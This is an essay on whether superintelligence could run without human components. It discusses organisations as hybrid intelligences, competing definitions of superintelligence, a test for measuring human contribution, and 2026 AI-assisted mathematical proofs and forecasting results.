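# Whether superintelligence can be built from information technology alone, without human components

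## Organisations as superintelligences, and the idea of one without people

Some computer scientists hold that people will be able to build a superintelligence from information technology alone, without human components. In the strict sense, a superintelligence is a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the loosest sense, superintelligences have existed for a long time, because companies and states do things that no single person could.

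A supermarket chain, for example, keeps tens of thousands of products on the shelves of a thousand shops, and no employee could explain how all of them get there. Software turns each day's till receipts into the next day's orders. Buyers negotiate with farmers, drivers deliver the goods, and much of the other employees' work is reading a screen and acting on it. The shelves would soon be empty without either the computers or the people. The inventor W. Daniel Hillis calls an organisation of this sort, made of people and information technology, a hybrid superintelligence. A pure machine superintelligence would run without any person doing any of the thinking or judging.

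### Wiener and Hillis on organisations

The comparison between organisations and thinking machines goes back to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), Wiener warned against handing decisions to learning machines without first examining how they would decide. He extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", his term for government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations. He reasoned that what a part is made of does not determine what it does, so if an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, the fact that they are alive does not make it safer.

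Wiener was writing only about people whom an organisation uses "not in their full right as responsible human beings". A clerk who copies figures from one ledger to another fits this description, and machines took over that job long ago. But Wiener never claimed that a machine part would do as well as a clerk who notices that the figures are wrong and decides to tell someone, which falls outside the description. The share of an organisation's work that resembles each of these tasks matters a great deal to any proposal to remove its people.

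Hillis (2019), a computer designer, took Wiener's remark literally in *The First Machine Intelligences*, a chapter of John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*. He thought corporations and bureaus were themselves the first artificial intelligences, and were already emerging when Wiener wrote. He added that these organisations consist of technology as well as people. Even in Wiener's day they could not operate without telephones, telegraphs, radios and tabulating machines, and today they need computer networks, databases and decision-support software. The combination of people and technology knows more, senses more and makes more complex plans than any individual.

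Hillis also argued that these hybrids have goals of their own. He described an oil company whose incentives and policies lead it to compromise on environmental safety for the sake of earnings, even though its managers and staff all care about the environment and none of them wants this. Hillis called such goals "true goals in the sense that they direct action". This is a weak sense of "goal", since a thermostat also has one by that test, but it is enough to support his practical point that an organisation's incentives may predict its conduct better than its members' good intentions. Having goals in this sense does not make an organisation a mind, and Hillis thought that these early intelligences were probably not conscious.

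Later the same year, Hillis (2019) set the idea in a longer history in *Emergences*, a talk to scientists and writers. He said that each time simple things organise themselves into something larger, the new whole eventually moves its information processing into a separate system, and most of the complexity grows there from then on. Chemical cycles acquired DNA, multicellular bodies acquired nerves, and societies acquired writing, then legal systems and computers. Hillis admitted that his account was imprecise and hoped somebody would one day state the pattern precisely. Even taken loosely, the pattern supports the case for hybrids better than the case for a machine on its own, because DNA still needs a cell and a brain still needs a body.

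Hillis similarly described present-day AI systems as the artificial brains of existing organisations, because companies and states pay for most of the computing. He thought that the human-like artificial mind of legend and fiction was possible but unlikely to emerge first, and that fascination with it stops people from noticing what is already emerging.

He went further and claimed that no individual can control a large company. He based this on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics under which a controller must have at least as many states as the thing it controls. The conclusion doesn't follow, because, as Hillis had explained in the chapter, a controller need only keep track of the states that bear on its own goals. A founder who cares only about market share may control that well enough without controlling the rest of what the company does.

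Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist who took part in the discussion, doubted that any of this was new. Citing the historian David Runciman, she dated these larger-than-human agents to industrialisation, and pointed out that individuals have since become, on average, healthier and better able to get what they want. The physicist Seth Lloyd objected that life expectancy, nutrition and height in England fell between 1730 and 1850. Hillis accepted that railways and the telegraph belonged to the same transition, but he thought the distinctive part was an apparatus of symbols and policies too large for any human mind to follow, which computers were now enlarging exponentially. In his most persuasive example, an employee could once ignore a company rule that was unkind or made no sense in the case at hand. Now software applies the rule, and the employee cannot solve the customer's problem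 even if he wants to.

Hillis wrote very little about whether a machine could do without people altogether. In the manuscript of the chapter, from when the book had the working title *Deep Thinking*, he wrote one sentence saying that we are close to being able to build superintelligences from pure information technology. He gave no argument for this and went on to discuss how such machines might regard people, how awkwardly they would fit into a world of territorial states, and four scenarios for their dealings with existing organisations. In the talk he was more cautious, and described AI taking over the world as something that might happen at some time in the future. His forecast is therefore weak evidence, whatever one thinks of his account of companies.

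The distinction between pure and hybrid is older than Hillis's use of it. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed superhumanly intelligent computers separately from large computer networks together with their users. He expected the route through people to be much easier, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". To build a machine mind, he thought, engineers would first have to work out what a human mind is. That reason has weakened, because developers now train large neural networks on data and get abilities from them that nobody had to understand beforehand.

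### Definitions of superintelligence

Whether a supermarket chain counts as superintelligent depends on whom it has to beat, and at how many tasks. Hillis required only that it beat any individual at some tasks, and said that hybrids are much weaker than people in other respects. By that measure, as Gopnik remarked in the discussion, a community of foragers may already be a superintelligence compared with its members. The economist Glen Weyl, in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), also counts democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences. This usage is legitimate, but a definition broad enough to include a band of foragers is of little help in asking whether a new kind of machine can exist.

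The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a stricter definition. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), as quoted by Vinge, defines such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is still with one person at a time, but it covers every intellectual activity. Good wanted the definition to be this broad because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that met it could design a better one. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors.

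In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human brains in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. It could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He wrote that companies and the scientific community do not qualify because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

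Calling companies "not intellects" excludes them by definition, and the example about conversation is weaker than it looks, since a company can always put an employee on the telephone. A better reason to deny that companies are superintelligences is that many tasks cannot be divided among people. A firm with a hundred thousand employees can design an airliner, which none of them could do alone, but it will play chess about as well as its best player and write a poem no better than its best poet. On such tasks an organisation can match the best human brain but not far exceed it, whereas Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to far exceed it in practically every field.

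Bostrom's wording is still the common one outside computer science. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a law paper on whether machines could become legal persons, describes superintelligence as exceeding the cognitive capacities of humans in almost all meaningful fields. It is unclear whether this means humans working alone or together, and surpassing one brilliant physicist would be much easier than surpassing the whole field of physics.

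Fourteen researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, removed the ambiguity by making the organisation the opponent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They keep "artificial superintelligence" for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They give the second term a concrete test:

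- The opponents are groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.
- Each group works for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and the textbooks of 2010.
- The machine must reliably do better than they do, and in a tenth of the time or less.

The limit to 2010 technology keeps the human standard from rising as tools improve. Without it, a group of experts could, in the extreme case, match any superintelligence by building one and using its answers. Ten years would not be enough to build one with 2010 technology. Genewein and colleagues also count the best result the group could achieve, whether through its most gifted member or through a team of the ideal size.

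The supermarket chain fails this test because it is good at groceries but has nothing to offer in number theory or vaccine design. Even at groceries, it would have to outdo an organisation of its own size that is better coordinated than any real company, and its only advantage would be technology developed since 2010. A company could conceivably win by filling itself with AI, but then its success would be mostly due to the AI. On single problems, AI may already have reached the level the test requires. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof, found with AI, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Specialists had worked on questions around that problem for much longer than ten years. The test, however, requires such results in virtually every field.

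*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of firms that may employ humans, AIs or both, also compares AI with a human organisation. It represents each worker as a point whose coordinates are the worker's competence in various domains and ability to coordinate with others. The average capabilities that a human-only firm can attain fill the convex hull of the human points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. The paper calls an AI inside the hull "minimal AGI" and an AI that dominates the hull superintelligent.

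An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so an AI that beats the best human on every axis passes this test. That makes the test easier than DeepMind's. It measures the quality of one worker, so a machine could pass it and still achieve less in a month than a research field achieves in a decade. What many such machines would achieve together depends on how well they coordinate. *Organizing Intelligence* calls an AI "supercooperative" if the average output per member of an AI-only firm grows without bound as the firm grows. Hillis observed that before modern information technology, most human corporations became less efficient as they grew and could not hold together.

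Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" standard, under which a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decided against it, partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, and partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no thinking to such a system, they would still be needed to get results from it that people find worthwhile. The rejected standard is still useful for distinguishing a machine that is superintelligent without human help from one that also gains almost nothing from that help. A machine might outdo every research field unaided and still do somewhat better with a few good mathematicians. It would still count as a pure machine superintelligence, which only has to reach the standard for superintelligence without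 human help.

### AI agents and the human in the loop

Anyone who tried to build such a system today would probably start with AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. At the supermarket, an agent that keeps the dairy shelves full might read the sales figures, check the weather forecast, write to two suppliers, place an order, and change it when a lorry breaks down. Several agents can split a large job between them, as departments do. Unlike a department, an agent can be copied exactly, including everything in its memory. Genewein and colleagues note that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A pure machine superintelligence might therefore resemble a company without people more than a single giant brain.

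Most organisations that use agents for anything important keep some decisions for people. A human in the loop is a person who must approve a system's decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. If the dairy agent can spend up to £5,000 by itself but needs a manager's signature above that, the manager is in the loop only for large orders. Hillis's employee, who sits in front of the screen and cannot override the rule, is not in the loop. The company could remove that employee without changing its decisions, but if it removed the manager, someone or something else would have to decide on the large orders. The number of people in a system is therefore a poor guide to how much it depends on human judgement.

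The claim that a superintelligence could do without people raises three questions. The first is whether this is possible, or whether some part of thinking and judging can only come from people. The second is whether it is near, given what AI agents can do by the end of 2026 and what people still do for them. The third is how it would change who makes decisions and who answers for them. Hillis assumed it was possible, asserted in one sentence that it was near, and wrote mainly about the consequences, so evidence on the first two questions has to come from other people's work.

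## What counts as a human component

A human component is a person whose work a system needs in order to perform as it does. That covers very different kinds of work, so the claim that a machine runs "without people" can be true of one kind and false of another. At the supermarket, the agent that keeps the dairy shelves full relies on people in six roles:

- A source supplies data or design. The shoppers whose past purchases taught the agent how much milk sells on a Friday are sources.
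- A goal-setter decides what the system should achieve, like the director who would rather throw some milk away than run out of it.
- A thinker does part of the reasoning. When a supplier goes bankrupt, a buyer may work out which farms could fill the gap.
- A judge decides whether a result is good enough, as the manager does who signs orders above £5,000.
- A physical worker moves, builds or repairs things, like the driver who brings the milk.
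- An answerable party has to explain what went wrong, bear the consequences and put it right. If the agent goes on ordering from a contaminated dairy, that falls to the head of food safety.

One person can hold several roles. A manager who refuses an order acts as a judge, and one who rewrites it also acts as a thinker. The roles are easier to tell apart in mathematics, where a problem often has a fixed statement and a definite answer.

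Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives a good example of a goal-setter. An employee asked the company's AI model, Claude, to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and left the mathematical choices to Claude. The attempt failed, but Claude improved a long-standing lower bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis, which nobody had asked it to do.

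The Decoder's *DeepMind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* includes examples of both thinkers and judges in its report on Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia. For one paper, Aletheia devised the overall strategy of a proof and mathematicians worked out the technical details, so the mathematicians did some of the thinking. In December 2025 the team also ran Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and only 6.5 per cent of its answers were useful. At that success rate, the answers are worth little until someone or something picks out the good ones.

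People wrote the final versions of all the Aletheia papers. The researchers reasoned that whoever signs a mathematical paper takes responsibility for everything in it, including the citations, and that only a human can do that. This is a reason to have someone accountable, but it doesn't affect whether the machine could find the proofs. A person may be needed before others will rely on a system, or for its legal position, and still add nothing to its performance.

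### Makers, raters and remote operators

People are not components of an AI system merely because it was made using their work. Every AI system has human sources, so if that were enough, a superintelligence without human components would be impossible by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. A mathematician's teachers may have been indispensable, but they are not part of the mathematician, who can go on proving theorems after they die. A model likewise keeps what it learned from people who are no longer writing.

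Some researchers draw the boundary more broadly. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, describe a slime mould in a maze as hybrid cognition. The mould has no nerves, but its network of tubes adapts until it connects the food sources by short paths. They count this as hybrid because the organism and a human-designed structure produce the solution together. That seems reasonable, but it makes the maze a component, and the experimenter who built the maze is no longer needed once the mould is inside.

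Solé and colleagues find the boundary harder to draw for xenobots, tiny living machines built from animal cells. Experimenters, AI design tools and robots all take part in developing them, so it is unclear where the organism ends. It helps to ask what the system is supposed to do. Once built, a xenobot can cross a dish without its designers, but a project that has to produce better xenobots every month still needs them.

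The same question determines which of a language model's sources are components. A model that answers questions about Roman history can rely on the books it has already learned from. A service that summarises the morning's news needs reporters to keep writing, unless it can find out for itself what happened. Those reporters are components as well as sources, because the service would get worse as soon as they stopped.

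AI companies pay raters to judge which of a model's answers are better, so that training can favour those answers. Raters are easy to overlook because users never see them. Once a model is finished, the ratings used to train it are in the past, like the books it was trained on. But if the company must collect new ratings to keep the model good at new tasks, the raters are as much a part of the system as the manager who signs the large orders.

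A remote operator who takes over a delivery robot whenever it gets stuck at a kerb is a simpler case, because the operator's reasoning is used during the journey itself. The operator may sit in another country or step in only once in a hundred journeys, but any journey that would otherwise end at the kerb still depends on a person.

### Cognitive and material independence

A system has cognitive independence if it can operate and improve without people to think or make judgments for it. It has material independence if it can keep running and growing without people's physical work. A system could have either without the other. A program that designs its own successors might still need electricians, and a fleet of robots that builds and repairs its own power stations might still need engineers to decide what it should build.

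Both kinds of independence allow people to set the system's goals, although a goal can be hard to distinguish from a hint. Someone who asks for a proof of a conjecture is setting a goal, but if they add that the answer probably involves a spinning vortex, they have done some of the thinking.

In a pure machine superintelligence, no human does any of the thinking or judging while it runs. It can still depend on power stations and chip factories, just as a physicist depends on farmers who do none of the physics. It could even depend on researchers to design its next version. It would then lack cognitive independence, which includes the ability to improve itself, but it would still be a pure machine superintelligence between one version and the next.

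### The removal test

To find out how much a system depends on people, one can compare its performance with them and without them over some period T:

*human contribution over T = (performance with people − performance alone) ÷ performance with people*

A result of 0 per cent means that the people add nothing, and 100 per cent means that the system achieves nothing without them. The figure is negative when people make the system perform worse, as usually happens when someone keeps overruling a strong chess engine.

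In an invented example, a system and its staff can solve 80 of 100 problems. When the staff stay at home for a week, the system solves 76. The human contribution over a week is therefore (80 − 76) ÷ 80, or 5 per cent. Then the staff stay away for a year. Mistakes in the system's notes pile up, the software it relies on changes, and new kinds of problem arrive that nobody has prepared it for. Over the year it solves 40 of every 100 problems, while with the staff it would still have solved 80. The human contribution over a year is therefore (80 − 40) ÷ 80, or 50 per cent.

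Both figures are correct, so whether this system needs people depends on the period considered. A demonstration lasting a few days can't establish that a machine would run without people for a year.

A fair test must keep the computing power the same and simultaneously remove everyone who shares a task. An airliner normally has two pilots, and either can land it, so removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The test can also treat roles separately, removing the thinkers and judges but keeping the technicians to measure cognitive independence. People may mark the final answers as long as the system never sees the marks, because the marking is then part of the test and not the system.

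The result applies only to the system as it stands. If a company's accountants all left tomorrow, it would soon stop paying its suppliers, but a company built around accounting software might keep paying its suppliers without accountants. A large human contribution therefore shows that people are doing something important, but not whether a machine could do it.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, instead measures independence by the share of the work done without people. Chojecki divides each change a system makes to itself into proposal, implementation and validation, scores each step, and takes a weighted average. By default, a proposal scores 1 if the system initiated it and 0 otherwise. The implementation score is the fraction of edits the system made automatically, and the validation score is the fraction of checks that needed no human label.

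Suppose a system proposes a change, makes all the edits, and leaves half of the checks to people. If the three steps are weighted equally, it scores (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.83. This score is more practical than the removal test because it can be calculated from records, without taking anyone off the work. But it would be the same whether the human checks were a formality or caught an error that would have ruined the system, and only removing the checkers would show which was true.

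Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" standard, which a system meets if adding a large group of people to it, once it can work alone, contributes almost nothing. If the best human organisations could solve 70 of the 100 problems in the invented example, the system would beat them with the 76 it solves in its week alone. It would still fail the obsolescence standard, because its staff raise the score to 80.

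Genewein and colleagues noted that the bar could rise much further if people used AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superintelligent range and so kept adding something. Of the six roles, a system that met the standard would make the thinkers obsolete, but it would still need the goal-setters to put it to worthwhile use.

### Five hard cases

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) appeared in late November, after ten days in which AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, among other results. It concluded that human researchers still "set the agenda, supply the initial strategies" and interpret the AI's output. If so, they are goal-setters, thinkers and judges. The table compares this claim with two familiar programs and three mathematical results from autumn 2026. It omits physical workers and answerable parties because in all five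 cases people keep the computers running and a person or company answers for the result.

| Case | Sources | Goal-setters | Thinkers during the work | Judges during the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Programmers and, for some engines, past players | Whoever starts the game | None | None; the rules decide who has won |
| Chatbot trained on human text | Writers and past raters | The user | The user, if the user corrects or steers it | The user, and raters if it needs new ratings |
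| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Earlier mathematicians | OpenAI's staff | Staff, who passed ideas between groups of agents | Staff, for the choice of direction; a proof checker, for the proof |
| 3-SAT (Anthropic) | Earlier computer scientists | Presumably Anthropic's staff | None for the core algorithm | AI models and a proof checker |
| Cohen–Lenstra (Google DeepMind) | Earlier number theorists | DeepMind's team | Agents for the first proof; a mathematician for its generalisation | AI reviewers and a proof checker, then the mathematician |

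A chess engine passes the removal test, but it isn't a pure machine superintelligence because it can only play chess. Some engines learned from human games and others by playing against themselves, but both kinds can now win without help. Whether a chatbot passes depends on how much its user contributes. A user who spends an afternoon correcting its draft has done some of the thinking, so the result is the work of a hybrid, whereas a user who copies out the first reply has contributed only the question.

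The Navier–Stokes case is the most complicated of the five. Mathematicians had long asked whether these equations allow a smooth flow to break down. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the result to 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to see how the agents could be both autonomous and directed.

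The staff first gave groups of agents different versions of several famous problems. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid always flows smoothly, and others that smooth flow can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the new solution to build on. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded.

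The agents sent 2.7 million messages and finished about 88 hours after the first one started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

On this account, the staff did the work of a good research director. They chose the problems, noticed which one was going well and made sure the groups learned from each other. This took judgment and some thinking, though the mathematical ideas they passed on came from the agents. OpenAI reported no comparison run in which the staff stopped intervening after the first prompt, so the size of their contribution is unknown. Without them, the agents might have taken longer, or many might have stayed on problems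 they couldn't solve.

The role of earlier human work is also disputed. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. It later connected the rumour with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. With extensive help from AI models, the two had proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth outside force. They credit the basic idea to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses an outside force, and Buckmaster doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose that approach within days.

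OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It had assigned the versions with an outside force, which are part of the official problem, to separate groups of agents. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

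Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asked what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came before it. That is a question about credit, and a source can deserve credit without being a component. If the pair's work did reach the model through its training, they would have a strong claim to recognition, but the agents would have needed no more from them during the 88 hours than from nineteenth-century mathematicians. The rumour, by contrast, influenced what the staff decided to try.

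Anthropic's result on 3-SAT involved far less direction. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible assignments, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case running time of every 3-SAT algorithm must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables. The algorithm also counts the assignments that satisfy the conditions.

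Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with "no human input". The model produced 14 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models write), whereas the Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion. Researchers later worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Somebody presumably chose the problem, so "no human input" probably means that people contributed none of the thinking. If so, the result is a clear exception to VentureBeat's claim that people supply the initial strategies.

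Machines did much of the judging too. According to Anthropic's paper, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. A label on Hexagon, the site where Anthropic posted the paper, gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts", so evidently a company can publish a proof before people follow all of it.

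The Cohen–Lenstra result involved a mathematician throughout, although he may have contributed little to the first proof. Whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but this can fail in the larger number systems called quadratic fields, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. DeepMind's agents proved one case of the prediction, that in the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields, the subgroup of elements whose fifth power is the identity has an average size of exactly 2.

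Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports the laboratory's account that Cogentic, a system of many agents, made the discovery under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and DeepMind. Pagano's own account suggests that his guidance did not include supplying the approach. A Chinese report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes a section of the paper in which he says that Cogentic first improved an upper bound that had stood for 26 years, and then proved that the average was bounded at all. The team pressed it to find the exact value, and it did. Pagano understood the argument well enough to see the idea behind it only after that.

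Cogentic also has its own judges. 新智元 describes one set of reviewing agents that looks for errors in each draft separately and another that compares drafts to find shared mistakes. Both sets treat every step as wrong until it is proved in the draft. The coordinating agent is not allowed to hold mathematical opinions, so it cannot favour an approach because it expects a particular answer.

Pagano then extended the idea from the prime five, the only case in the original proof, to a general method for every odd prime, and gave it back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of a 1971 theorem and to show that the class number, the size of the class group, is divisible by three for a positive proportion of quadratic fields. Without Pagano's thinking, the work up to the first proof would probably have changed little, but the project might have missed most of what followed unless the agents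 had found the general method themselves.

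## The argument that every human part can be replaced

The simplest argument that a pure machine superintelligence is possible starts with an existing organisation and replaces its people one job at a time. At the supermarket chain, software might take over the dairy orders first, then the negotiations with farmers, then the choice of where to open the next shop, until people do none of the thinking or judging. The argument has five premises:

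1. Some organisations already outperform any individual.
2. A machine can do each cognitive job in them at least as well as a person can.
3. Machines can take over these jobs one by one without damaging the whole.
4. Nothing that people contribute by being human is indispensable.
5. Digital speed, copying and shared memory then lift the result above any human organisation.

Without premise 5, the argument would prove at most that a grocery chain could run without people and sell groceries about as well as before, which would not make it a superintelligence.

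Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, since nobody could design an airliner alone. But adding people does not always help. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people, of AI systems and of both, reports that each new member contributes less as a group grows. Performance can even fall, because coordination takes more effort and individuals feel less accountable. The best way to connect the members depends on the problem. When a group can reach a good solution by steady improvement, it does best if everyone sees everyone else's work. On problems with many promising dead ends, people do better with fewer connections, because the whole group is then less likely to settle on the same mediocre answer. This helps the replacement argument a little, because if an organisation's abilities come partly from how its members are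 connected, a designer can connect machines in the same way.

### Doing each job as well as a person

The evidence that machines can match people is clearest in jobs with scored results, such as forecasting, which companies and governments pay people to do. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments that compare AI bots with the best human forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions.

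Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in the following season a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That is close to a tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90 per cent of the time. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 is a tie) |
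|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its conclusion on the institute's own benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. Forecasters are given the current price with these questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August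 scored worse than the price they had been given. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of the forecasters, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price.

A program that only copied the price would therefore have beaten most competitors on those questions. The price also reflects the thinking of the traders who set it, many of whom are people. An AI system that needs a good market price to forecast well still has human thinkers among its components, even if it never communicates with them. The Metaculus result is therefore better evidence for premise 2 than parity on market questions, though bots there may also look up people's predictions.

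Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. Its paper *Not So Fast* describes a case in which others reacted to news about the US central bank while the superforecasters barely changed their estimate, and the superforecasters turned out to be right. The paper argues that an AI system anchored to market prices can't show this restraint, because its estimates move with the market. In its work for clients, the company has found no language model equal to its forecasters, but it admits that the sample is small. It also cites professionals' large leads on Metaculus, which had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

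Even if machines were clearly better at forecasting, they might still be worse at negotiating with farmers. The writer Kevin Kelly based a general objection on this kind of unevenness in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium, that predates today's language models. Kelly argued that intelligence is not a single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, far more than any person could, but that does not rank squirrels above people in intelligence. He added that every design involves trade-offs. Different machines can beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he expected the same of machines that think.

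But one thing can be better than another even if no single scale measures both. A car that is faster, safer, cheaper and more comfortable than its rival is the better car, however the buyer weighs those qualities. Similarly, a system that outdid groups of experts at virtually every task would be superintelligent even if nobody could give its intelligence a number. Trade-offs limit a single design more than they limit an organisation, which can employ different specialists for different jobs. Kelly's own catalogue of possible minds includes a global mind made of millions of dumb ones.

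He is right, however, that success at one kind of thinking doesn't automatically carry over to another. A machine that excels at mathematics may be mediocre at judging whether a supplier is honest. Premise 2 covers every cognitive job in an organisation, but so far there is good evidence for only a few of them.

### The abstraction barrier

Inventing new concepts is one job that machines may be fundamentally unable to take over. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn mainly from human writing, so they may be confined to the concepts people already have. They might recombine these at great speed and still never arrive at a new one, the way people once arrived at force and gravity. The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the paper, and it challenges premises 2 and 4.

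Lerchner (2026) argued in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation is a description of a physical process and depends on a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who divides continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. The voltages in a computer chip, for example, vary continuously, and they represent ones and zeros only because engineers decided to count some voltages as one and others as zero. If computation needs someone with experience to define its symbols, then manipulating the symbols cannot create experience. The paper allows that a machine could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution and never because of its program.

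The argument for the abstraction barrier adds the further step that if an experiencing agent must supply the symbols, a computer without experience can only work with symbols that someone has already supplied. This confuses the encoding with the patterns expressed in it. Engineers chose which voltages count as one, but that choice doesn't limit which patterns of ones and zeros a program can learn to use. For example, the designers of a chess program decide how it stores a position, but the program can still learn to recognise a kind of advantage that no player has ever named.

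*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against the objection that a computation is simply a mechanism, with no mapmaker involved. It argues that two very different machines can run the same computation, so the computation must be something they share, and somebody has to decide which machines belong together. It also warns against inferring that a system has experiences because it behaves as if it did. Both points may be correct, but they concern consciousness. The critical essay *Computation Enables Action* also disputes Lerchner about consciousness, finding it absurd that a conscious machine should be impossible when there is nothing magical about brains. The replacement argument requires only that a machine reproduce the behaviour of the human part. Simulating a proof produces a real proof, even though simulating a storm produces no rain. If a machine found a new concept that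 physicists could use, the physics would be equally good whether or not the machine felt anything.

There is also some direct evidence that programs can form concepts. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) gives an operational definition of having an abstract concept and describes a very simple learning program that met it. The program inferred that its surroundings contained variables it could not observe directly, and used them to deal with new experiences. Physicists did something similar, on a much larger scale, when they inferred an unseen force from the movements of planets. However, the researchers designed both the program and the definition, and a variable in a small artificial world is much simpler than gravity.

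Genewein and colleagues give a different reason to take the barrier seriously. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as models get today, but containing only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

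They are probably right, but a person who had read only those books would fail as well. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In between, thousands of people built telescopes, measured the speed of light and invented new geometries. The example shows how much a discovery depends on earlier discoveries and observations. Because the people and the machine in it have different starting points, it doesn't show that people have an ability that machines lack.

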